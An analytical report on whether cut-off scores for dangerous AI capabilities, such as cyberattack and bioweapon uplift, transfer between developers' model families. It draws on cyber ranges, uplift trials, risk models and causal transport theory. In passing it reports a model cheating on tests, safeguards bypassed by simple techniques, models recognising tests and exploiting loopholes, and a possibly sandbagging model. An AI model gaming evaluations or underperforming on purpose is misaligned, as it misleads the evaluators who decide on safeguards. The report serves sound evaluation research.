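# When a dangerous capability threshold set on one developer's AI models holds for another's

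## Test scores, cut-offs and the problem of a new model family

AI developers and government institutes test new models for abilities that could help someone do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. A developer or regulator usually describes the dangerous ability in words, as a capability threshold, and then needs a test score, called the cut-off, at which to add safeguards or start further testing. The evidence that a cut-off indicates the dangerous ability comes from the models on which somebody checked it, and those mostly come from one or two developers. Another developer's model may reach the same score without having the same ability.

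In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated one of its models as "High" in cybersecurity under its own safety rules. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold. The label still led to safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and set up automated monitors that send high-risk traffic to a weaker model, GPT-5.2.

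In June the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run or alter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested it on 70 short cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched two models released in the same month as each other, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at all four difficulty levels. If a regulator had set its cut-off at that score because it took the score as a sign of danger in OpenAI's model, should it have treated GLM-5.2 as equally dangerous?

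AISI also ran a more realistic test, in which a model attempts a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network, known as a cyber range. The range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing at about the same point as Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. The security company Irregular found much the same in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). The model had comparable technical depth on short, bounded tasks, but it solved nothing in a suite of multi-stage attacks on which Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better.

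The short-task score therefore probably overstated how far GLM-5.2 would get in a long attack, relative to the models used to interpret that score. The regulator would have erred on the side of caution, but the next error could go the other way. The comparison is uncertain because AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence. AISI also made no special effort at elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Some of the gap between the models could be due to differences in the testers' effort.

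GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex belong to different model families. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture, a training mix and post-training methods (the tuning that follows the initial training). The source family is the one on which somebody set a cut-off, and the target family is the one to which they now want to apply it. The reference outcome, here The Last Ones, is a result that is more realistic and takes more resources to measure than the proxy test that stands in for it. A risk predictor is a formula that turns proxy test scores into a probability of the reference outcome.

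### From a score to a decision

Deciding on safeguards from a test score takes several inferences: from the score to an underlying capability, from the capability to the chance of the reference outcome, from that chance to the real-world risk, and from the risk to whether to act. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, draw on the theory of psychological testing to argue that each inference of this sort has its own conditions that must hold. They use the comparison of a bridge with several spans, where one failed span can be enough to undermine the conclusion, however sound the others are.

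The step from score to capability is often harder than it looks. A model may have seen the answers in training, or testers may get more out of one model than another. Even without these problems, a score can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Researchers once rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by imitating the original way of collecting pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, while their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about error rates elsewhere. This is a problem for cut-offs, which are absolute numbers. Knowing that the target model ranks between two familiar models on a test doesn't settle what its score predicts.

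Short tasks don't test everything that determines whether a capability leads to the reference outcome. GLM-5.2's stall on the range is an example, though an unclear one, because AISI could not tell from the runs whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

The gap between the reference outcome and real-world outcomes is wider still. The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its builders deliberately included. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of cyber tests and incidents, warns against reading such tests as estimates of how likely real incidents are. Biology offers a clearer example. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing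 a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But writing the protocol was one of several obstacles, and a later laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They asked experts, some human and some simulated by language models, how a given benchmark result would change the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the human estimates of uplift (how much a model's help adds) spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. Their mapping starts from a benchmark result and doesn't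 account for whose model produced it. This is a reasonable simplification for a first attempt, but it assumes that the same result implies the same uplift for any developer's model, which may not hold for a new model family.

### The scale, the relation and the cut-off

Carrying a threshold over to a new model family can mean carrying over the measuring scale, the relation between score and outcome, or the cut-off. Any one of these can fail to carry over even if the other two do. For example, a thermometer reads the same in two hospitals, but a temperature of 39°C may mean malaria far more often in one than in the other. Even if it means malaria equally often in both, the hospital with the safer drug can reasonably start treatment at a lower temperature.

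A measuring scale holds across model families when equal scores mean equal ability, and there are good reasons to worry that they don't. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote itself, whose answers no model could have seen. Cheating was part of the problem with GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, as *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported from tests by Irregular. The choice of test matters too. *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (SC Media, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a bug-finding benchmark, but did less well than Western models on other security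 and coding tests.

Even if the scale is perfect, the relation between score and outcome can differ between families. GLM-5.2 looks like an example: it has the same short-task ability as Opus 4.6 but made less progress through the network. In principle, the scale can also be wrong while the relation between true ability and outcome holds. If leaked answers add ten points to every score in a family, that relation may be unchanged, and subtracting ten points corrects the scores.

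The cut-off can be wrong even when scale and relation both hold, because it depends on how serious a mistake would be and what anyone can do afterwards. OpenAI can reroute suspicious requests or withdraw a model. Zhipu can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests by staff at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu's, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If two models have the same chance of completing an attack, a regulator could sensibly set a lower cut-off for the one that nobody can recall.

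A cut-off can also lead to the right decision when the estimated relation between test scores and risk is wrong. If a regulator would act on any chance of a completed attack above 5%, it would act whether the chance was 30%, as a predictor estimated, or 20%, the true figure.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

Risk predictors usually work in log-odds, and so do some of the scales on which testers compare models. A test that UK AISI and CAISI ran jointly in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can illustrate the idea. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a cyber test, in 1 of 10 attempts, while the strongest model the two bodies had tested completed it in 7 of 10.

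As probabilities, these are 0.1 and 0.7. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for Kimi K3 and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the stronger model. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of the odds, −2.20 and 0.85. An even chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The stronger model has 7 times Kimi K3's probability of success but 21 times its odds. This difference matters when a study reports its result in odds, as the virus-protocol study did.

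The point of the exercise is that probabilities get stuck at 0 and 1, while log-odds run from minus infinity to infinity, so one can add to them freely. A simple risk predictor is then a straight line:

log-odds of the reference outcome = *a* + *b* × score

The intercept *a* sets the general level of risk and the slope *b* sets how steeply risk climbs with the score. A target family might need a different *a*, a different *b*, or both. If its *a* is lower by 1, a model with a 70% chance under the old formula actually has a 46% chance, and a model with a 10% chance under that formula has about a 4% chance.

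CAISI's capability scale works the same way. A model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, which raises a 10% chance of success to 53% and a 70% chance to 96%.

### The comparison with medicine

Doctors have long had this problem. A formula that uses age, blood pressure and other measurements to predict a patient's risk of death may be accurate at the hospital that produced the data but inaccurate at another. The usual remedy starts with external validation, which means testing the formula on patients from another setting before relying on it there. The analogy with AI is fairly direct, with a tested model corresponding to a patient, its scores to the patient's measurements, the reference outcome to death or recovery, and a model family to a hospital.

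Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, explain that checking a formula in a similar population tests whether its performance is reproducible, while checking it in a deliberately different one tests whether it is transportable. They expect performance to change in the different setting, because the patients differ and because the same measurement may predict a different amount of risk. In one example, they took a formula for death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 2,188 patients in the western United States, and applied it to 38,642 other patients. The formula predicted the overall number of deaths almost exactly, but it predicted too many among patients with a predicted risk above 20%. Applying a cut-off to a new model family calls for the same kind of check.

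But the comparison has severe limits. Even the small original sample behind the heart-attack formula included 135 deaths. By contrast, there are only a few frontier AI developers, and each model family has only a handful of models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Testers can run one model ten times, which is impossible with a patient's heart attack, but while they learn a lot about that model this way, they learn little about related models.

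Model families are also less separate than hospitals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that it was trained on their outputs. This remains unproven. If something like this is true, a threshold might carry over better than one would expect between different developers' models, and a successful check would be weaker evidence that the threshold holds for an unrelated family. Unlike a patient's blood chemistry, a model's test results can also change because the model has noticed it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues note that AI models increasingly tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

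The most serious problem is that there are almost no observed catastrophes against which to check a prediction. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its skill at building cyber exploits. GLM-5.3 later reached similar skill with openly available weights, which provided the closest thing yet to a natural experiment. More than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged that little had visibly changed. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. Disclosed vulnerabilities aren't attacks, and it is hard to tell how many of them trace back to any one model. The reference outcome in AI therefore nearly always has to come from a simulation or a controlled trial, and inferring actual harm from that outcome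 takes judgement.

### Why anyone carries thresholds over

It would be best to run the realistic test on every new model, but this is only sometimes feasible. A full run on The Last Ones cost AISI only about 85 dollars in computing for the Opus models. The main expenses are having experts build each range and running human uplift trials, which need participants. The biological trial needed 153 people in a laboratory. New models arrive faster than this work can be done. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and launched GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber skills a month after the launch.

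Developers sometimes already draw conclusions about one model from another. In August 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which the company had already placed below its High level for biological risk, and found that gpt-oss performed worse. This result supports placing gpt-oss below High too only if a given score means roughly the same for both models. That is easier to assume when one company made both than it would be for models from OpenAI and Zhipu.

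Outside evaluators often have to rely on limited tests because they don't have adequate access to the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Because of how the company hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than their estimate for any other model they compared. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

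## What gives a dangerous capability threshold its meaning

A cut-off score is meaningful only if someone can explain what it is supposed to indicate. Part of the explanation is the wording of the capability threshold. The rest is an anchor, which is evidence that connects test scores to the ability the threshold describes. Developers and researchers use four main anchors: the scores of human experts, trials of how much a model helps people, attacks on cyber ranges, and expert estimates used in risk modeling. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

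### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July. Anthropic last updated the policy's web page on 2 December and still listed that version as the newest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remained the foundation of the company's approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. In shortened form, their thresholds for biology and cybersecurity are:

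| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Biology, upper level | Can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human intervention | None |
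| Cyber | None | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Stated point of comparison | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | For novices in biology, the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |

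The three lower thresholds for biology look alike, but the last row shows that their points of comparison differ. Suppose a new model helps a weapons team exactly as much as the best models of 2023 did. It adds nothing by Anthropic's point of comparison for novel weapons, but Google DeepMind's would count all the help that those older models already gave. A measurement of uplift made for one company's threshold therefore can't be used for another's until somebody checks what the control group was allowed to use.

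The cyber thresholds differ more deeply, because OpenAI's describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. A score that predicts successful attacks on a test network might be enough to show that a model meets OpenAI's threshold. Showing that it meets Google DeepMind's would also require estimating how many people would use the model for attacks and how much damage they would do.

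Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. In version 2.2 the company wrote that cyber abilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear, and it dropped the category in version 3.0. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High, yet it triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, which shows that a developer can take precautions without a threshold. The company handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd to leave cyber out of the company's core threats.

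### When nobody fixes the test result in advance

None of these descriptions contains a test score. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy did name in advance the evaluations that would indicate that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic stopped doing this in version 3, saying that AI is developing too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

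There are good reasons not to define a threshold by a fixed test score. A fixed test soon becomes too easy, and a developer that has promised to act on one number may feel free to ignore other evidence. But without a fixed score, a regulator who wants to apply Anthropic's biological threshold to a model from Zhipu has no cut-off to use. The regulator could look up the scores of models that Anthropic has already judged. If a model that scored 40 was below the threshold and a model that scored 60 was above it, the cut-off might lie somewhere in between, or other evidence might have decided both cases. The regulator can still use Anthropic's argument, but has to check each step of it on Zhipu's model.

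Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it would like third parties to judge such arguments. One outside attempt shows how much work that takes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's conclusion that this model could not replace the experts needed for a novel weapon, and pointed out that the conclusion depended on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for this threshold dated from May. Anyone applying the same reasoning to another company's model would need to recruit people for the evaluations again.

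A threshold's wording can also change. Until May 2026, Anthropic's upper biological threshold covered models that significantly help capable teams to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, that on a literal reading "many models already" gave significant help. Anthropic (2026) then revised the threshold to match more closely the threat it had in mind, and the current version concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts. Thezvi objects that this excludes other ways a model could help. A cut-off that fitted the earlier wording is therefore weak evidence of where the cut-off for the current wording should be, even for Anthropic's own models.

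Companies often act before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied its lower biological threshold to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence, and it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra. Google DeepMind, whose biological threshold is worded similarly, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below it. Gemini may have been less capable, or Google DeepMind may have used different tests or been less cautious. The score of the first model to get a label reflects the company's tolerance for doubt as well as the model's ability, so anyone who uses that score as a cut-off also adopts that tolerance.

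Google DeepMind makes part of its caution explicit through "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company that a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. The right size for the safety buffer between the two thresholds depends on how fast the company's models improve and how often it tests them. A developer that improves its models faster, or tests them less often, would need a lower alert threshold even if a given test score meant the same for both companies.

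### Comparing models with human experts

The simplest way to anchor a threshold is to give experts the same test. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers the kind of practical knowledge that laboratory workers gain through experience. Anterola and colleagues put the experts' score at about 22% and GPT-5.5's at about 52%. The experts' score doesn't depend on any developer's model, which is an advantage when applying one developer's threshold to another's models.

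Beating the experts was a poor indicator of danger. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 30%, and OpenAI placed it below High. Anterola and colleagues list scores for six models, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic, and all six beat the experts. They conclude that expert-level performance on this test can be a precondition for a biological cut-off but can't trigger it. Similarly, Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a biological design task, and Anthropic treated this as a necessary but insufficient sign of the ability to help with novel weapons.

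An expert baseline does not account for the person using the model. OpenAI's High threshold is about what a novice can do with a model, and a novice may misunderstand a correct answer, fail to notice a wrong one, or lack the manual skill to carry out the instructions.

### Randomised trials of uplift

A randomised uplift trial measures the user directly. Researchers assign people by chance to work with or without a model and then compare their results. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether the participants contribute anything or simply pass on what the model produces. Vaccaro and colleagues then express uplift as a ratio:

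*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

If *U* is 1, the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model but somebody succeeds with it, *U* is infinite, which they would treat as a reason for the highest level of scrutiny.

The two trials described in the CSIS guide show why the choice of outcome matters. Models helped non-experts in biology write a protocol but had no significant effect on their laboratory work. A cut-off based on the first result would be much lower than one based on the second.

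The protocol trial's odds ratio of 4.7 also isn't the same as *U* = 4.7. If 10% of people write a feasible protocol without a model, the odds ratio implies that 34% do with one, so *U* is 3.4. If 50% succeed without a model, 82% do with one, and *U* is only 1.6. When the outcome is a success rate, *U* can't exceed 2 if half the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues like *U* because it has no units and so allows comparisons between tasks, but two developers testing equally helpful models could get different values because one recruited more skilled participants.

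How much the laboratory trial's null result shows depends on how small an effect the trial could have detected. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so a trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold uplift. If 5% of people would complete the work unaided, then by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 76 people per group to detect a fivefold uplift and about 715 per group to detect a doubling. Under that assumption, the laboratory trial's 153 participants were roughly enough to detect a fivefold uplift but far too few to detect a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether an effect lies within limits chosen in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference" as if it showed safety.

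A doubling isn't an arbitrary choice either. Anthropic fixed *U* = 2 in advance as a signal in trials that scored the protocols people wrote. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic measured 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the rise towards 2 and the later reversal may not be real. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the trial as a test and held back. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND had found no significant difference between attack plans people made with the language models of the time and those made with the internet alone.

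Trials also can't use the actual dangerous task, so researchers need a safe substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it predicts performance on similar tasks with an *R*² above, for example, 0.25 in new data, explaining more than a quarter of the variation. That is a low bar, because at 0.25 the typical error would still be 87% as large as if researchers ignored the substitute and always guessed the average.

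### Cyber ranges

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, give cybersecurity thresholds a better basis. A model that completes the range called The Last Ones has carried out a whole simulated attack, so evaluators don't have to guess from its scores on short tasks whether it could.

However, the evidence that gives range results their meaning comes from few model families. Anterola and colleagues rely on six models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the first of these to complete the whole attack, and Anterola and colleagues propose any completion as the cut-off. They chose it partly because OpenAI and AISI had each already considered that level of ability important, and partly because the step from no completions to some is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%.

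But "none" depends on how much computing the testers allow, because a model that never finishes at one budget may finish at a larger one. When testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues therefore make the budget and the test software part of the cut-off.

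A range also measures a model working alone. It doesn't measure how much the model would help a criminal who does some of the work, or how many criminals would try.

### Expected harm

A risk model tries to fill these gaps with estimates. Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into pathways, each a type of attack by a type of attacker, and calculate for each one:

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

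Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm per success. They do this once with AI and once without, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences:

additional harm = sum over pathways of (*N* × *P* × *h* with AI − *N* × *P* × *h* without AI)

In an invented pathway, 1,000 attempts a year each have a 5% chance of success, and each success causes 1 million dollars of harm, so the baseline is 50 million dollars a year. If a model raises attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 8%, expected harm rises to 120 million, of which 70 million is due to AI. Another developer's model with the same benchmark score might also raise attempts to 1,500 but raise the chance of success only to 6%. Expected harm would then be 90 million, of which 40 million is due to AI. Applying the first model's estimate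 to the second would overstate the chance of success by a third but the additional harm by three quarters, because subtracting the baseline magnifies the error. A modest difference between model families can therefore cause a large error in the estimate of additional harm.

The paper's central estimate is that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause 67.9 billion dollars of additional harm a year. About 49.7 billion of that would come from less skilled attackers, through methods such as phishing and common malware, and 18.3 billion from more capable attackers.

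Two inputs come from outside the paper: the range results and an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (between $100 billion and $1 trillion). The authors assumed nearly everything else, including how the $500 billion divides among ten pathways, how many attempts AI adds, how much AI raises the chance of success in most pathways, and how much each way of releasing a model changes the harm. They also held *h* fixed and assumed that AI gives defenders no help. They chose the pathway values to add up to $500 billion, so the large share for less skilled attackers results from their modelling choices and is not a finding.

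Anterola and colleagues acknowledge all this and firmly conclude only that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. They take the $1 billion figure from SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, though the law applies it to a single incident. Their estimate scales with the baseline, so if cybercrime did $100 billion of harm a year, the model would still add about $13.6 billion. This is somewhat reassuring, but changing the baseline doesn't test the assumptions about extra attempts and extra successes, which depend on the particular model's abilities.

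Expert estimates for one attack don't always hold for another, let alone for another model. For one pathway, Anterola and colleagues borrowed the chance of success at each stage from a study in which experts considered a ransomware attack on a smaller company. The experts expected AI to help most with getting in and running malicious code. On The Last Ones, a test of taking over a network, models had the most trouble moving between machines and getting data out. When Anterola and colleagues varied the figures for those two stages, the chance of completing the whole pathway ranged from about 5% to 12%. They left this pathway out of their dollar total.

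### Why biology has no number

The same equation fits biology, with casualties in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues declined to put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that *N* is effectively zero in the modern record. Nobody has observed the success rate of the complete process, and the harm per attack is hypothetical. Incident data can in principle correct a wrong estimate for cybercrime, but experts on biology have no such data to check their guesses against, however carefully they make them.

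The structure of the problem makes these guesses matter more. An attacker has to get through several stages, so the overall chance is a product:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Each factor is the chance of passing a stage, given success at the earlier ones. Models have improved most at the stages that depend on information, while the remaining barriers are mainly physical or involve hands-on skill. If a model raises the chance of passing a planning stage from 50% to 100%, the overall chance doubles, for example from one in a million to two in a million, and further improvement at that stage cannot raise it.

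This is only partly reassuring. Some stages can be passed by more than one route, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. Laboratory automation and specialised design tools are also starting to lower the remaining barriers. Anterola and colleagues would want a cut-off to respond to uplift at the difficult stages, but no single test covers the whole process, has been validated across companies and is still hard enough to separate new models. Until there are estimates for each stage, a numerical cut-off for biology would look more precise than the evidence allows.

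### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

To avoid running a human trial for every new model, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using old trials to predict the results of new ones, with a regression of the form:

*U* = *β*₁ × benchmark 1 + *β*₂ × benchmark 2 + … + *β*ₙ × benchmark *n*

Researchers would estimate the coefficients *β* from models that had been through both the trials and the benchmarks. For a new model, they would run only the benchmarks and calculate *U*. They could save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a preset level. In this report's terms, the method is a risk predictor with a human trial as its reference outcome.

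We can try this on the little data that exists. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% on the Virology Capabilities Test, with an uplift of 1.82, and Opus 4.5 scored about 38%, with an uplift of 1.97. On a straight line through these two points, uplift rises by 0.05 for each percentage point. Opus 4.6 scored about 42%, so the line predicts an uplift of 2.17, above Anthropic's signal, but evaluators found that model slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.5, at 52%, the line predicts 2.67. OpenAI called that model's biological uplift "modest" but didn't measure it in Anthropic's trial.

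A line through two points is very weak evidence, and the disappointing result for Opus 4.6 may be noise. Still, the prediction was wrong for the next model from the same developer, which should have been the easy case. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the method as a way to assess a new minor version of a model, and applying it to another company's model is a much bigger step.

Such a regression might cover only three developers' models today, since the company uplift studies that Vaccaro and colleagues name come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise existing studies for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. If OpenAI's models appeared to give less uplift than Anthropic's at the same benchmark score, we couldn't tell whether the models or the trials caused the difference.

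Even three perfect, identical trials would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the differences between each family's uplift and the regression line follow a bell curve. With data on many families, a 95% prediction interval for a new family extends about 2 standard deviations to either side of the average difference. With three families, it extends about 5, because three families give a poor estimate of how much families vary. With two, it extends more than 15, and with one it can't be calculated at all. Testing more models from the same developer makes that developer's line more precise but doesn't narrow this interval much.

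Using more benchmarks doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A regression on three benchmarks with an intercept has four coefficients, so it fits any four models perfectly and leaves no way to estimate its error. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together as models improve, so it is hard to tell which benchmark predicts uplift.

A better source of data would be a single trial that randomly assigned people to models from several developers, with one shared control group. If 5% of people succeed unaided and the trial must detect a fivefold uplift, as assumed earlier, testing five developers' models would require about 460 participants. The trial would be three times the size of the laboratory trial and would provide one uplift figure for each of the five model families.

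## How model families differ in ways that break a threshold

Suppose a trial found that one developer's models helped people more than another's, even though both had the same benchmark scores. A regulator would need to know why before choosing a fix. If one developer had trained its models on questions like those in the benchmark, a different set of questions might solve the problem. But more questions of the same sort wouldn't help if the models differed in a skill the benchmark doesn't test.

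### Three kinds of difference

Let *x* be a model's test score and *y* the reference outcome, such as whether the model completes a simulated attack (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). Two families can differ in the distribution of their scores, P(*x*), in the probability of the outcome at a given score, P(*y* | *x*), or in how the test turns ability into a score.

A cut-off still holds when families differ only in P(*x*). If the target family's models score higher, more of them reach the cut-off, but a given score still indicates the same risk. Medical researchers call this a difference in case mix. It does change how often an alarm is right. Suppose the cut-off is 60, and the chance of completing the attack is 10% at a score of 60 and 50% at a score of 80. If the models above the cut-off all score about 60 in one family and about 80 in another, one in ten of them can complete the attack in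 the first family and half can in the second. A regulator who judged the cut-off by its share of correct alarms might think it had failed in the lower-scoring family, though a score of 60 indicates the same risk in both.

The other two differences can invalidate a cut-off. One is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the relation between score and outcome, and the other is a change in measurement, which alters the scale of the scores. Testers see only scores and outcomes, so a change in the scale looks to them like a change in the relation. Testing both families under the same conditions may remove a difference in measurement, but if the relation itself has changed, someone has to measure outcomes on the target family.

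### The condition for carrying a cut-off over

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when the result of an experiment in one population holds in another. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then add a marker that points to every quantity whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Leaving a marker out is also an assumption, namely that the mechanism is the same in both. Their theorems concern the effects of treatments, but their rules for reading a diagram also work for predictions. A simple diagram for a capability test has two lines:

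training mix → capability → outcome

capability → score ← elicitation

The model family is the marker. It points to the training mix and to elicitation, because developers differ in both, and it may also point directly to the score or the outcome. A risk predictor carries over if

P(*y* | *x*, source family) = P(*y* | *x*, target family)

for every score *x*. In other words, once someone knows a model's score, finding out which family it belongs to shouldn't change the probability of the outcome. A single cut-off needs this equality only at the cut-off score, as long as risk rises with the score in both families.

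To see what could break the condition, split the probability by the model's true capability, *c*, and write *F* for the family:

P(*y* | *x*, *F*) = sum over *c* of P(*y* | *c*, *x*, *F*) × P(*c* | *x*, *F*)

If the outcome depends only on capability, the first factor is P(*y* | *c*), which is the same for every family. The second factor is the probability that a model with this score has capability *c*. By Bayes' rule,

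P(*c* | *x*, *F*) is proportional to P(*x* | *c*, *F*) × P(*c* | *F*)

So a threshold holds for both families if the test gives equally capable models the same scores and capability has the same distribution in each family. Suppose capability averages 50 in the source family and 40 in the target family, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. Models that score 60 then have an average capability of 55 in the source family but only 50 in the target family, because a high score from a generally weaker family is more likely to be luck. If the random error has a standard deviation of only 2, the averages are 59.6 and 59.2. A difference in distribution can therefore be ignored only when the test is precise.

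The condition fails if there is an arrow from family directly to the score, because equally capable models then get different scores. It also fails if an arrow from family to the outcome bypasses the tested capability. For example, families may differ in their ability to keep a long plan going, which short tasks don't measure.

The arrow from family to elicitation is a less obvious problem, because the testers' effort has no effect on a later attack. Pearl and Bareinboim explain the general problem with two independent coin tosses. If you know that at least one coin landed tails, and then learn that one landed heads, you can infer that the other landed tails. Capability and elicitation become linked in a similar way once you know the score, because both raise it. If two models score 60 and one was tested with a much smaller computing budget, that model is probably more capable. Testers can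 correct for this by using the same elicitation for both families, or by recording the elicitation and including it in the predictor.

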